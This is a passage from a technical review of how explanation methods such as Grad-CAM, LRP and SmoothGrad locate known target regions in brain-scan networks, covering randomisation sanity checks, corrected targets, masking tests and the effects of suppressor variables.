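Software then stretches the result to the size of the scan. The method is based on the assumption that the last layer represents large, whole objects. A standard ResNet-50 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to a 7 by 7 grid. If a brain scan shrinks by the same factor of 32, each cell measures about three centimetres on each side, while the cortex is only a few millimetres thick. Better training does not make the grid finer. Siegel and colleagues also tried earlier layers, which have finer grids, but the maps still missed most of the target regions.

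Grad-CAM's last step also causes a problem in regression, because it sets the scores to zero wherever the features lower the prediction. Siegel and colleagues took the absolute value of every brain map before grading it, but this cannot recover the lost scores.

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. For a single unit it gives the same scores as the gradient, but the two differ more as the effect builds up over many layers.

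The split in the MS experiment may come from how each method's formula handles positive and negative signals. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and the LRP rules that Siegel and colleagues used treat the two differently, and all three gave the ventricles more weight in patients. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient treat them alike, and all three gave the ventricles less weight. One experiment cannot prove that this difference caused the split. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient did well in the tests on targets with a known location, which makes it more likely that the network relied less on the enlarged ventricles. This evidence is indirect, however, because ageing has no single location in the brain.

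### Maps from networks with random weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back, and compared the new maps with the originals. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images.

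"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced trained weights with random ones in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and in smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. In another test, which used a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. Someone looking at that map could not have told that the network's accuracy on new digits was at chance.

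With Input × Gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. The method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so the image's shapes show up in the scores whatever the gradients are. For example, where a digit's background is exactly zero, the score is zero for any network.

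Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a trained network. The output closely resembled some of the maps. They used a tiny network to trace the resemblance to the convolutional design. This network slides one filter of 3 by 3 pixels over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are switched on. In a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out in the map even though the filter is random.

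In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld questioned what failing the test means. They trained networks on images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network had to name the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the right object for each network, and it passed the test because these maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph, the labeled object often also has the strongest edges, so a correct map is hard to tell from an edge map.

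The most detailed criticism of randomization tests came from a group that included several of LRP's developers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly when the network's weights were randomized, but they did better than the gradient methods in a test that replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell.

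Part of the trouble lies in the measure of similarity. Many studies use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which for two patches A and B is:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The μ's are the average scores, the σ²'s the variances, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance between its maps is about zero, so the second fraction is also close to zero and the maps count as completely different. Noise therefore gets an excellent score on this test, and speckle in a gradient map improves that map's score.

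The other problem is that randomising weights can leave some of a network's original behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to part of an image, that part cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed much the same. Strong activations also tend to outweigh weak ones. If one set of units is at least ten times as active as another of equal size, and both feed into a unit with random weights, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker set about a 3% chance of contributing as much as the stronger.

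Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the network's weights. They advise using the randomisation test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass. Their argument against ranking is convincing, but it also supports a concern about brain maps. If strong activations dominate a map regardless of what the upper layers have learned, and the borders of the ventricles produce strong activations, a map could mark the ventricles for almost any prediction target.

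Researchers have since repaired the test and continue to use it. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other checks whether maps become more complex once all the weights are random, instead of comparing the maps themselves. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the original test to a new method with standard software. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary check and cites the criticism, while *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but drops SSIM.

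The result of a randomisation test depends on how one measures the similarity between explanation maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which concerns medical images, one method's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical in pattern. But the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance.

Passing the test is a poor guide to whether a method will work on brain scans. Grad-CAM passed in 2018 but often failed to find the right region in the experiments by Siegel and colleagues. Input × Gradient did well in those experiments, although its maps had looked suspiciously stable to the eye.

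### Brain scans and photographs

Grad-CAM and LRP are also the methods neuroscientists use most. Siegel and colleagues took counts from two reviews of medical imaging. One lists 23 brain-imaging applications of Grad-CAM and its close relatives, and 5 of LRP. The other lists 9 and 3, respectively, and only one of SmoothGrad.

To find out why popular methods did badly, Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on photographs. They used a two-dimensional ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and replaced the known brain regions with outlines of the labelled objects. They excluded objects that covered more than half the picture, which left 7,769 outlines. They scored each map by relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside the correct region.

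The methods ranked in the opposite order on brain scans and photographs. LRP and Grad-CAM scored well on photographs, where SmoothGrad, the best method on brain scans, was comparatively weak. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the design of LRP and Grad-CAM suits photographs. The earliest advice on choosing LRP rules came largely from looking at the maps, and later studies tested the rules on photographs. The basic rule gives noisy maps, while the recommended combinations give sparse maps with clean outlines around objects. Researchers who preferred clean outlines may have built a bias towards edges into the method. In a brain scan, the volume of a deep structure shows up more as a gradual change in brightness than as a sharp border, and the sharpest borders surround the ventricles and the brain stem. Consistent with this explanation, LRP did much better when the target was the ventricles,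 although it still marked unrelated areas.

Grad-CAM explains a prediction in terms of the network's last convolutional layer. In a network trained on photographs, that layer can represent a whole dog. But a white matter lesion is only a group of unusually bright voxels, so the last layer may not represent it separately, and the lesion may be smaller than one cell of the layer's grid.

The comparison shows that a method's rank on photographs does not carry over to brain scans, but the two tests differed in more than their images. The photograph task was classification, while most of the brain tasks were regression. Siegel and colleagues discarded negative scores for the photographs but took absolute values for the brain scans. The outlined objects could fill up to half the picture, so a coarse map had a better chance of landing inside them. The outlines are also only a proxy for what the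 network used. If the network identified a husky partly by the snow, a faithful map would mark the snow and score lower than one that simply traced the dog.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added two small round lesions to half of their images and trained networks to tell which images had them. They made two versions of the data with the same lesions but different backgrounds, either a cloud-like noise pattern or a slice from a brain scan. Average accuracy was 98.3% on the noise and 94.2% on the slices.

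The quality of the maps varied strongly with both the method and the background, which was either brain slices or noise. The plain gradient did fairly well on both backgrounds. LRP with its basic rule did well on the brain slices but less well on the noise, where the networks were more accurate. Guided backpropagation partly reproduced the background and gave clearer maps on the noise. The gradient and basic LRP marked lesions in images that had none, mostly on the brain slices. These results support the view that image type affects explanation methods, though the lesions were artificial and the images two-dimensional.

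### The case for LRP

The poor results for LRP came from particular rules. Siegel and colleagues say they found no fundamental flaw in LRP, and their best evidence is that Input × Gradient did well on the brain targets. In a network of ReLU units without added constants, Input × Gradient is equivalent to LRP with the basic rule in every layer, so passing relevance backwards can work on brain scans. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad to Input × Gradient mainly because SmoothGrad needs no zero point.

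They tested four combinations of rules, using the default settings of a software library written by researchers close to LRP's developers. All four used the epsilon rule in the last layer and either the z-plus or the alpha-beta rule in the middle layers. None used the gamma rule, which strengthens positive contributions but keeps the negative ones in the same sum. With γ = 1, the positive contributions in the earlier example double to 6 and 4, the negative one stays at −4, and the scores become 1, 0.67 and −0.67, so input C keeps a substantial score. Binder and colleagues used this rule in some of their work on photographs, so the four combinations do not cover everything an LRP specialist might try. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that researchers should justify.

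The defence has limits, because most users apply the defaults. Siegel and colleagues also discussed their implementation with two of LRP's developers, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, and found the same pattern of results with a different network design, DenseNet-121.

They suggest three possible reasons why the default rules failed. The rules may pull relevance towards sharp borders between fluid and tissue, they may lose signals that lower the prediction, or voxels with extreme brightness may inflate the scores around them. Separating these causes would require changing one rule at a time. The supplement to their study has a heading for such an analysis, but beneath it is only a note that the material has moved to a separate manuscript. No such manuscript appears to be public as of December 2026.

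Supporters of LRP can also cite studies in which its maps made biological sense. Böhle and colleagues found high relevance in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, in patients with Alzheimer's disease. *Towards the interpretability of deep learning models for multi-modal neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2022) applied LRP to groups of networks trained to predict age from the scans of 2,637 people. The networks' average error was 3.4 to 3.9 years, and the maps highlighted enlarged ventricles, white matter lesions and shrinking tissue, all known features of ageing.

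*The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) compared the relevance maps of 1,855 people with separate measurements of their brains. Relevance correlated with the thickness and volume of the cortex, the condition of white matter tracts and, most strongly, the volume of the ventricles (r = 0.69). It did not correlate consistently with perivascular spaces, the fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, although these also change with age. Relevance in the cerebellum was higher than expected.

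These results show that LRP maps contain information about ageing, but not that the maps are faithful. LRP distributes the predicted age across the image as relevance, so an older person's map may contain more relevance in total. Older people also have larger ventricles and thinner cortex. Relevance could therefore correlate with these features even if LRP put some of it in the wrong place, unless the analysis controlled for age. The strongest correlation is the hardest to interpret, because a bias towards high-contrast borders would also give larger ventricles more relevance. The result for perivascular spaces is better evidence for LRP, because a map that only tracked age should have correlated with them too.

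LRP might therefore work on brain scans with better rules, but researchers need a sound way to choose them. If they pick the rules whose maps look most plausible, they will repeat what happened with photographs. In the project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* (2026–2028), the University of Tübingen plans to compare explanation methods across network designs, using targets with a known location in the brain. Researchers could also tune LRP on these targets if they set some aside for the final test.

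## Building a target whose location in the brain is known

If a network predicts the volume of the hippocampus and its map marks the ventricles, the map doesn't show whether the network used a proxy or the explanation method made an error. Siegel and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping the scans unchanged and changing the number the network had to predict, so that only one region of the brain carried information about it.

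Earlier tests on brain images often changed the scans instead. Budding and colleagues altered the brightness inside two circles, each ten pixels across. The advantage of inserting such artificial lesions is that the experimenter knows exactly which pixels differ between the two kinds of image. But the network then learns to detect artificial discs, and a method that explains this well may do worse on real anatomy. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, raise a similar objection to tests that grade a map by altering the pixels it marks. The altered images may resemble nothing in the training data, which makes the network's response to them hard to interpret.

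### Removing the variation that regions share

One of the ten targets is the mean brightness of the right pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The raw measure is a poor target for testing maps. When Siegel and colleagues correlated it with the brightness of every voxel, only 15% of the significant voxels lay in the area they had marked out around the pallidum. A network could have used any of the others as a proxy.

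The correction has six steps:

1. Gather related measures. For a deep structure, these are the 99 UK Biobank measures of deep structures, and for a fold of the cortex they are the 444 measures of the cortex.
2. Drop every measure of the target region, on both sides of the brain. For the right pallidum, this means the volume and brightness of both pallida, which leaves about 95 measures.
3. Run a principal component analysis on the remaining measures. It replaces them with new variables, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The first component captures as much of the variation between people as a single variable can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left.
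4. Regress the raw target on the first k components.
5. Keep the residual, the part of the target that the components do not predict. This is the corrected target.
6. Repeat with different values of k, and choose the one whose correlation map is best confined to the region.

If r is the raw measure, z₁ to z_k are a person's scores on the components and the b's are the regression coefficients, the corrected target c is:

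c = r − (b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_kz_k)

The first components probably reflect things like head size, age and scanner settings, which affect many measures at once. An invented example with one component and a coefficient of 0.4 shows what the subtraction does. All values are in standard deviations from the average:

| Person | Raw brightness (r) | Component (z) | Predicted from z | Corrected target (c) |
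|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Q | 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

P and Q have equally bright pallida, but P's is only a little brighter than one would expect from the rest of P's brain, whereas Q's is much brighter than expected.

Step 2 leaves the left pallidum out of the set because it resembles the right one. If it stayed in, the regression would use it to predict the right pallidum and would remove much of the local signal along with the shared variation. Leaving it out also keeps any resemblance between the two sides in the corrected target, so the left pallidum could still be a proxy for the right.

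Choosing k is the least rigorous step. Siegel and colleagues increased it five at a time, or one at a time for the brightness targets, on which they developed the method. At each setting they correlated the corrected target with every voxel in 5,000 scans and looked at the result. For the pallidum, significant correlations covered the whole brain with no components removed, were partly localised with 3 removed, and were confined to the pallidum with 15 removed. They acknowledge that judging this by eye is subjective. Another researcher might choose a different k and get a somewhat different target.

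It is also unclear how many components they finally removed. The text of their companion paper gives a range of 20 to 75 for the two brightness targets, but its results table lists 175 for the pallidum and 120 for the putamen. The table also lists 145 for the hippocampus and 125 for the caudate. All four figures are impossible under the procedure described, because about 95 measures cannot yield more than about 95 components. Without the leading 1, they become 75, 20, 45 and 25, which all fit the ranges in the text, so the table probably contains a typing error. The companion paper is evidently still a draft, since the caption of its overview figure describes all the figure's numbers as placeholders.

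If 75 is right, the correction removed five times as many components as the illustration needed, and the target became the brightness of the pallidum relative to nearly everything else the software measures in the deep brain. The cortical targets required removing even more components, from 100 for the thickness of the postcentral gyrus to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus. Siegel and colleagues connect this with how areas of the cortex develop and age together.

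### Blanking out the region

A correlation map tests one voxel at a time, but a network can combine thousands of weak signals. Siegel and colleagues therefore set every voxel in the target region to zero and trained new networks on the altered scans. These networks could learn to predict the target only from voxels outside the region, so a low R² suggests that those voxels cannot predict it, or at least that training could not find a way to do so.

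The table gives R² for the raw target, the corrected target, and the corrected target with the region blanked out. The last column gives the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the region after correction.

| Target | Raw | Corrected | Region blanked out | Significant voxels inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of right pallidum | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Brightness of left putamen | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
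| Volume of left hippocampus | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Volume of left caudate | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Thickness of right postcentral gyrus | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Thickness of left short insular gyrus | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Area of left gyrus rectus | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Area of left orbital gyrus | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |
| Volume of left lateral ventricle | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
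| Volume of brain stem | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |

For the pallidum, R² fell from 0.74 to 0.00 when the area was blanked. If the blanked area covered only the right side, this also suggests that the model was not using the left pallidum as a proxy. Results were similar for eight of the other nine targets.

The brain stem is the exception, since the network still reached an R² of 0.31 with it blanked out, two fifths of the original score. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to the brain stem's extensive connections and its large, well-defined shape. A simpler reason may be that they removed only 15 components for this target, fewer than for any other, so more of the shared variation could have remained. Either way, a map for the brain stem that marks other regions may be correct. The supplement lists the ventricles as a second exception, but the table shows 0.00 for them.

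The last column makes the thickness targets look worse than they are. Almost half of the significant voxels for the insular gyrus lay outside it, but the network could not predict the target without the gyrus. With 5,000 scans, a correlation below 0.1 can be statistically significant but nearly useless for prediction.

Correction lowered R² for every target except the pallidum, and most for the cortex. This is partly because the raw measures were easy to predict from shared variation. The software's measurement errors also remain in the residual and make up a larger share of what the network has to predict. The correction therefore helped create the difference between easy and hard targets. The comparison with the raw scores is approximate because those scores come from the validation set.

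It is somewhat unclear how much of the brain the masking test removed. Siegel and colleagues widened the blanked region by a margin to include the borders of each structure. The companion paper gives this margin as 20 mm in its methods section and 2 mm in its appendix. If the pallidum were a sphere of 2 millilitres, with a radius of about 8 mm, a 2 mm margin would enlarge the blanked region to about 4 millilitres. A 20 mm margin would enlarge it to about 90 millilitres, which would include most of the putamen and much of the thalamus. With the larger margin, the test would show only that the information lies within 2 cm of the pallidum.

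The companion paper also describes an 18-layer network, while the main study used one with 50 layers. This difference probably matters less, because the 18-layer network learned the corrected targets well when the region was visible.

### Artificial diseases and real lesions

Many diseases affect several parts of the brain at once, so Siegel and colleagues also invented two diseases with two sites each. In the first, a person counted as a patient if the corrected area of the gyrus rectus was above the 60th percentile and the corrected volume of the caudate was at or below the 40th. The second combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus in the same way. They excluded anyone between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measure and used everyone else as controls. This left 7,407 patients and 21,839 controls for the first disease, and 7,258 patients and 22,010 controls for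 the second.

A network needs information about both regions to do well on these tasks. About half of the remaining people have a large gyrus rectus, and about half of those are patients. A network that had perfect information about the area of the gyrus rectus, but none about the caudate, would be right half the time for people with a large gyrus rectus and always right for everyone else. Its accuracy would be about 0.75, no better than labelling everyone healthy. The actual accuracies were 0.83 and 0.80, so the networks must have used information about both measures.

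For a more realistic pattern, Siegel and colleagues trained a network on about 44,400 T2 FLAIR scans to predict the volume of a person's white matter lesions. These lesions become more common with age and accompany stroke and dementia. The network reached an R² of 0.93. UK Biobank supplies an outline of each person's lesions, drawn by a program called BIANCA, and these outlines served as the ground truth, so the correct region differed from person to person.

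The location is less certain for this target than for the corrected ones, because Siegel and colleagues report neither a correction nor a masking test for it. Older people tend to have both more lesions and larger ventricles, so the network could have used the ventricles as a proxy. The target also counts only lesions next to the ventricles, and it is unclear whether the outlines had the same restriction. If they included lesions deeper in the white matter, a map could score higher for marking tissue that did not count towards the target. Their remaining task, predicting age, has no known location, so they could only compare its maps with published findings on ageing.

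### Scoring a map

Before evaluating a brain map, Siegel and colleagues take the absolute value of every score, smooth the map over about 4 mm and divide it by its 99th percentile. They then keep only the highest 1% of scores. Using lower cutoffs hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

Their main measure is relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of a map's total score that falls inside the ground-truth region. For the corrected targets and the artificial diseases, the region includes a 2 mm margin, and software fits the region's outline to each person's brain. The lesion outlines have no margin, because the lesions differ from their surroundings in brightness rather than shape.

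The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of maps in which the correct region ranks among the top three. Regions are ranked by the 99th percentile of the scores inside them, so that a few stray voxels don't determine the result. The atlas has 191 regions, so a random ranking would succeed less than 2% of the time. Siegel and colleagues count the top three regions because the grooves next to a target fold often rank highly and may carry information about its border.

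To calculate the false positive rate (FPR), they widen the region by 2 cm. A map counts as a false positive if even one score outside this wider region exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores inside it, and the FPR is the share of maps that are false positives. This differs from the usual statistical definition, under which the rate would be the share of irrelevant voxels that the map marks.

An invented map for the right pallidum shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose that after processing it has scores in only four places:

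| Place | Distance from the pallidum | Total score | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pallidum with 2 mm margin | – | 30 | 0.9 |
| Right putamen | under 2 cm | 12 | 1.0 |
| Right thalamus | under 2 cm | 6 | 0.5 |
| Left hippocampus | over 2 cm | 12 | 1.2 |

Of the total of 60, 30 lies in the right place, so RMA is 0.5. The pallidum ranks third, behind the left hippocampus and the putamen, and that rank counts as a hit. If the 99th percentile over the whole 2 cm zone is 0.8, the hippocampus exceeds it, so the map is also a false positive.

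The doubt about the masking margin affects RMA. In this example, the 18 points in the putamen and thalamus are counted as errors under RMA. If the masking test blanked out only a 2 mm margin, it supports counting them as errors, because the putamen and thalamus were still visible and the network could not use them. If the margin was 20 mm, the test gives no information about those regions. Counting everything within 20 mm as correct would raise RMA from 0.5 to 0.8. The FPR avoids the problem because it excludes everything within 20 mm. To justify that distance, the supplement cites an earlier finding that scans contain effectively no information about the target beyond it, which suggests that the masking margin was 20 mm.

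RMA also depends on the size of the region, because a map that marked the whole brain evenly would score higher for a large structure than for a small one. A map can also get a perfect score while missing part of the target. For the artificial disease of the gyrus rectus and caudate, a map that marked only the caudate would score 1. Siegel and colleagues calculated the TPR only for single regions, so their scores do not show whether a method found both sites of a disease.

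Arras and colleagues, who devised RMA, deliberately did not require a map to cover the whole region, because a network may need only part of an object. They tested maps from a network that answered questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what colour a particular object was. Their 10,000 images each showed three to ten geometric shapes on the same uniformly grey surface. They could reasonably treat marks on this background as mistakes because they had chosen it to contain no information, but a brain scan has no such background.

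### Marks outside the region

Siegel and colleagues treat any score outside the target region as an error of the explanation method. The masking test cannot show that these scores are errors, because R² would also fall to about zero if the original network had used suppressors elsewhere in the brain.

Persons P and Q show why using suppressors can help a network predict a corrected target. Their pallida are equally bright, but their corrected targets are 0.4 and 1.6. A network that used only the pallidum's brightness would make the same prediction for both. To tell them apart, it must also estimate the component z from information spread over the rest of the brain. But a regression residual is uncorrelated with the variables in the regression, so z alone does not help predict c, which makes it a suppressor.

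The voxel correlation maps cannot detect the use of a suppressor either, because they relate each voxel to the target separately. *cc-Shapley* argues more generally that importance scores measuring one feature at a time miss information that only a combination of features provides.

A short calculation shows how much could depend on suppressors. Let the raw measure r have a variance of 1, and let S be the share of it that the components explain. The corrected target c then has a variance of 1 − S, and its covariance with r is also 1 − S. The best linear prediction of c from r alone has:

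R² = (1 − S)² / ((1 − S) × 1) = 1 − S

If the components explain 40% of the variance in the raw measure, a network that measured the region perfectly but ignored everything else would reach an R² of only 0.6. The networks reached 0.88 for the volume of the caudate. The raw volume alone could produce that score only if the components explained at most 12% of its variance, which seems unlikely because people with larger heads tend to have larger brain structures.

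The networks may have needed suppressors less than this calculation suggests. Software had aligned every scan to a standard template, which usually involves rescaling the head. A rescaled scan shows the caudate at its size relative to the head, so the image already includes part of the correction. The caudate itself may also contain information about the shared variation, such as signs of ageing in its shape. The calculation therefore shows that suppressors can improve a network's predictions, but not how much these networks used them.

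If the models did use suppressor variables, many explanation methods would mark them. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) showed this algebraically for most of the methods it studied. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same for several methods, including LRP. It also cautioned that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields.

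Siegel and colleagues discuss the objection at the end of their supplement's section on corrected targets. They write that correction makes the network interpret the region relative to the rest of the brain, and they accept that this could plausibly produce scores outside the region. They answer that suppressors are "a rather technical insight of model behavior", and that in medicine an explanation should prioritize regions directly related to the target. They also consider the corrected targets more realistic because doctors, too, have to judge the size of a structure against a patient's general loss of tissue.

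An example in *cc-Shapley* supports their concern about how people read explanations. In it, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but if the person ate 100 units of carbohydrate, breakfast accounts for the whole rise above 85. For a given glucose reading, a good model therefore lowers its risk estimate when breakfast was large, and a faithful explanation will show this. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

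But the answer changes what the test measures. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguish explanations that reflect what a particular model does from explanations that reflect relationships in the data. They compared a version of the same method for each purpose. Loan applicants' predicted risk of default fell faster when they changed the features ranked highest by the version true to the model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the version true to the data found more of those 40. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the versions depends on the application.

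By this distinction, Siegel and colleagues reward maps that are true to the data, so a method could score lower for correctly showing that the network used a suppressor.

The number of points it would lose depends on how the network estimates the shared variation. Suppose a linear network averages 4,000 voxels in and around the pallidum and subtracts the average of a million voxels elsewhere. A perfect gradient map gives both groups the same total score, so RMA is 0.5 before any processing. If processing keeps only the highest-scoring 1% of the image's 7.2 million voxels, it keeps the 4,000 pallidum voxels and about 68,000 of the others. Each of the others has a very small score, so RMA rises to about 0.94. But if the network estimates the shared variation from just 20,000 voxels around the ventricles, all of them are kept and RMA stays at 0.5.

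The FPR is much less sensitive to suppressors. Even with 20,000 voxels around the ventricles, each scores only a fifth as much as a voxel in the pallidum, so the map is not a false positive. It would be a false positive only if the network drew its estimate of the whole brain from an area smaller than the target. Suppressors could therefore explain a low RMA more easily than a high FPR, at least for gradient maps of a nearly linear network.

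Marks outside the region may also have nothing to do with what the network learned. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. It was a useful clue only in the first version, and the networks trained on that version relied on it. Their score for ranking dogs above cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Yet all five explanation methods, including two versions of LRP, marked the watermark strongly in every case, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods marked that area, while its usefulness as a clue explained at most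 3%.

The ventricles stand out in a brain scan. If a map for the pallidum marks them, the network may have used them as a suppressor, or the method may simply respond to strong contrast. The masking test cannot distinguish these explanations, but the opposite experiment, training a new network on scans with everything except the target region blanked out, could help. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse. If R² for the pallidum stayed near 0.74, the network would not need the rest of the brain, and it would be much safer to treat marks outside the pallidum as errors. If R² fell sharply, some of those marks could be faithful. Siegel and colleagues do not report this experiment.

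## Testing explanation methods on easy and hard targets

Each corrected target belongs to one brain region, but networks predict some targets much better than others. R² ranges from 0.27 for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a small fold of cortex, to 0.88 for the volume of the caudate. This range let Siegel and colleagues check whether an explanation method still finds the right region when the network predicts poorly. If good prediction made a map trustworthy, the maps should be best for the caudate and worst for the insular gyrus.

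### Scores for eight targets

The table lists eight of the ten targets in order of R², leaving out the brain stem and the lateral ventricle. A good method ranks the right region among its top three, giving a true positive rate (TPR) near 1, and does not strongly mark places more than 2 cm from it, giving a false positive rate (FPR) near 0. The Grad-CAM maps use the network's last convolutional layer, as is usual. The LRP maps use the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) in every layer except the last, which uses the epsilon rule.

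| Target | R² | Grad-CAM TPR | LRP FPR | SmoothGrad TPR | SmoothGrad FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of caudate | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Brightness of pallidum | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Brightness of putamen | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Volume of hippocampus | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Thickness of postcentral gyrus | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
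| Area of orbital gyrus | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Area of gyrus rectus | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Thickness of short insular gyrus | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The R² values come from 18-layer networks and the maps from 50-layer networks. Siegel and colleagues report the same R² range, 0.27 to 0.88, for the 50-layer networks, so the two sets of values are probably close, although targets with similar values could rank in a different order.

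SmoothGrad found the right region in at least 99% of test scans for every target, including the insular gyrus, the hardest target. On the same network and scans, LRP strongly marked distant parts of the brain 98% of the time.

The clearest comparison is between the average brightness of the right pallidum and that of the left putamen. Both are deep structures, and both targets have an R² of 0.74. Grad-CAM found the pallidum in 71% of the scans and the putamen in 0%. A random ranking would find the putamen in 1.6% of the scans, so Grad-CAM did worse than chance and must have consistently highlighted other places. It also found the hippocampus in only 6% of the scans, despite an R² of 0.72.

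SmoothGrad located the putamen in 99% of the scans, using the same network on which Grad-CAM failed. Both methods explained the same predictions, so predictive performance cannot account for the difference. The network predicted the white matter lesions even better, with an R² of 0.93, but Grad-CAM failed to locate those reliably too.

A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When Siegel and colleagues took the Grad-CAM maps from the third of the network's four groups of layers instead of the last, the TPR rose from 0.06 to 0.65 for the hippocampus but fell from 0.84 to 0.08 for the caudate. For LRP, replacing the rule in the first layer with one that spreads relevance evenly over the inputs lowered the FPR for all eight targets, for example from 0.28 to 0.11 for the pallidum. These changes did not affect R² because the networks stayed the same.

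LRP's false positive rate (FPR) depends more on the type of target than on R². The FPR was 0.83 and 0.98 for the two measures of cortical thickness but 0.22 and 0.32 for the two measures of cortical area, even though the R² values for area lie between those for thickness. The other three combinations of LRP rules show the same gap, and across all four the FPR was at least 0.63 for thickness and at most 0.35 for area.

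SmoothGrad generally had few false alarms. Its FPR was at most 0.01 for the four deep structures and between 0.02 and 0.22 for the four cortical targets, which are harder to predict. Within the cortex, however, the FPR was highest for the postcentral gyrus, even though it had the highest R² of the four. More than a fifth of the maps for this target had a strong mark far from the gyrus.

### The correlation with R²

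Siegel and colleagues do not report how strongly these scores correlate with R². The values in the table give a correlation of 0.27 between R² and Grad-CAM's TPR, and −0.28 between R² and LRP's FPR. Both have the sign expected if better prediction went with better maps.

With only eight targets, a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant, and neither does. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.53 to 0.82 for Grad-CAM and from −0.82 to 0.53 for LRP, so the table is compatible with a fairly strong relationship or with none. Both correlations also depend heavily on the insular gyrus. Without it, the Grad-CAM correlation drops to 0.01 and the LRP correlation changes sign, to 0.22.

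A similar calculation suggests that target type matters for LRP. Sorting the eight targets into brightness, volume, thickness and area accounts for 91% of the variation in LRP's FPR, whereas R² accounts for 8%. Sorting them into four random pairs would account for about 43% on average, so the 91% is less impressive than it sounds but still well above chance. Target type accounts for 38% of the variation in Grad-CAM's TPR, which is no better than chance, so it doesn't help predict where Grad-CAM will fail.

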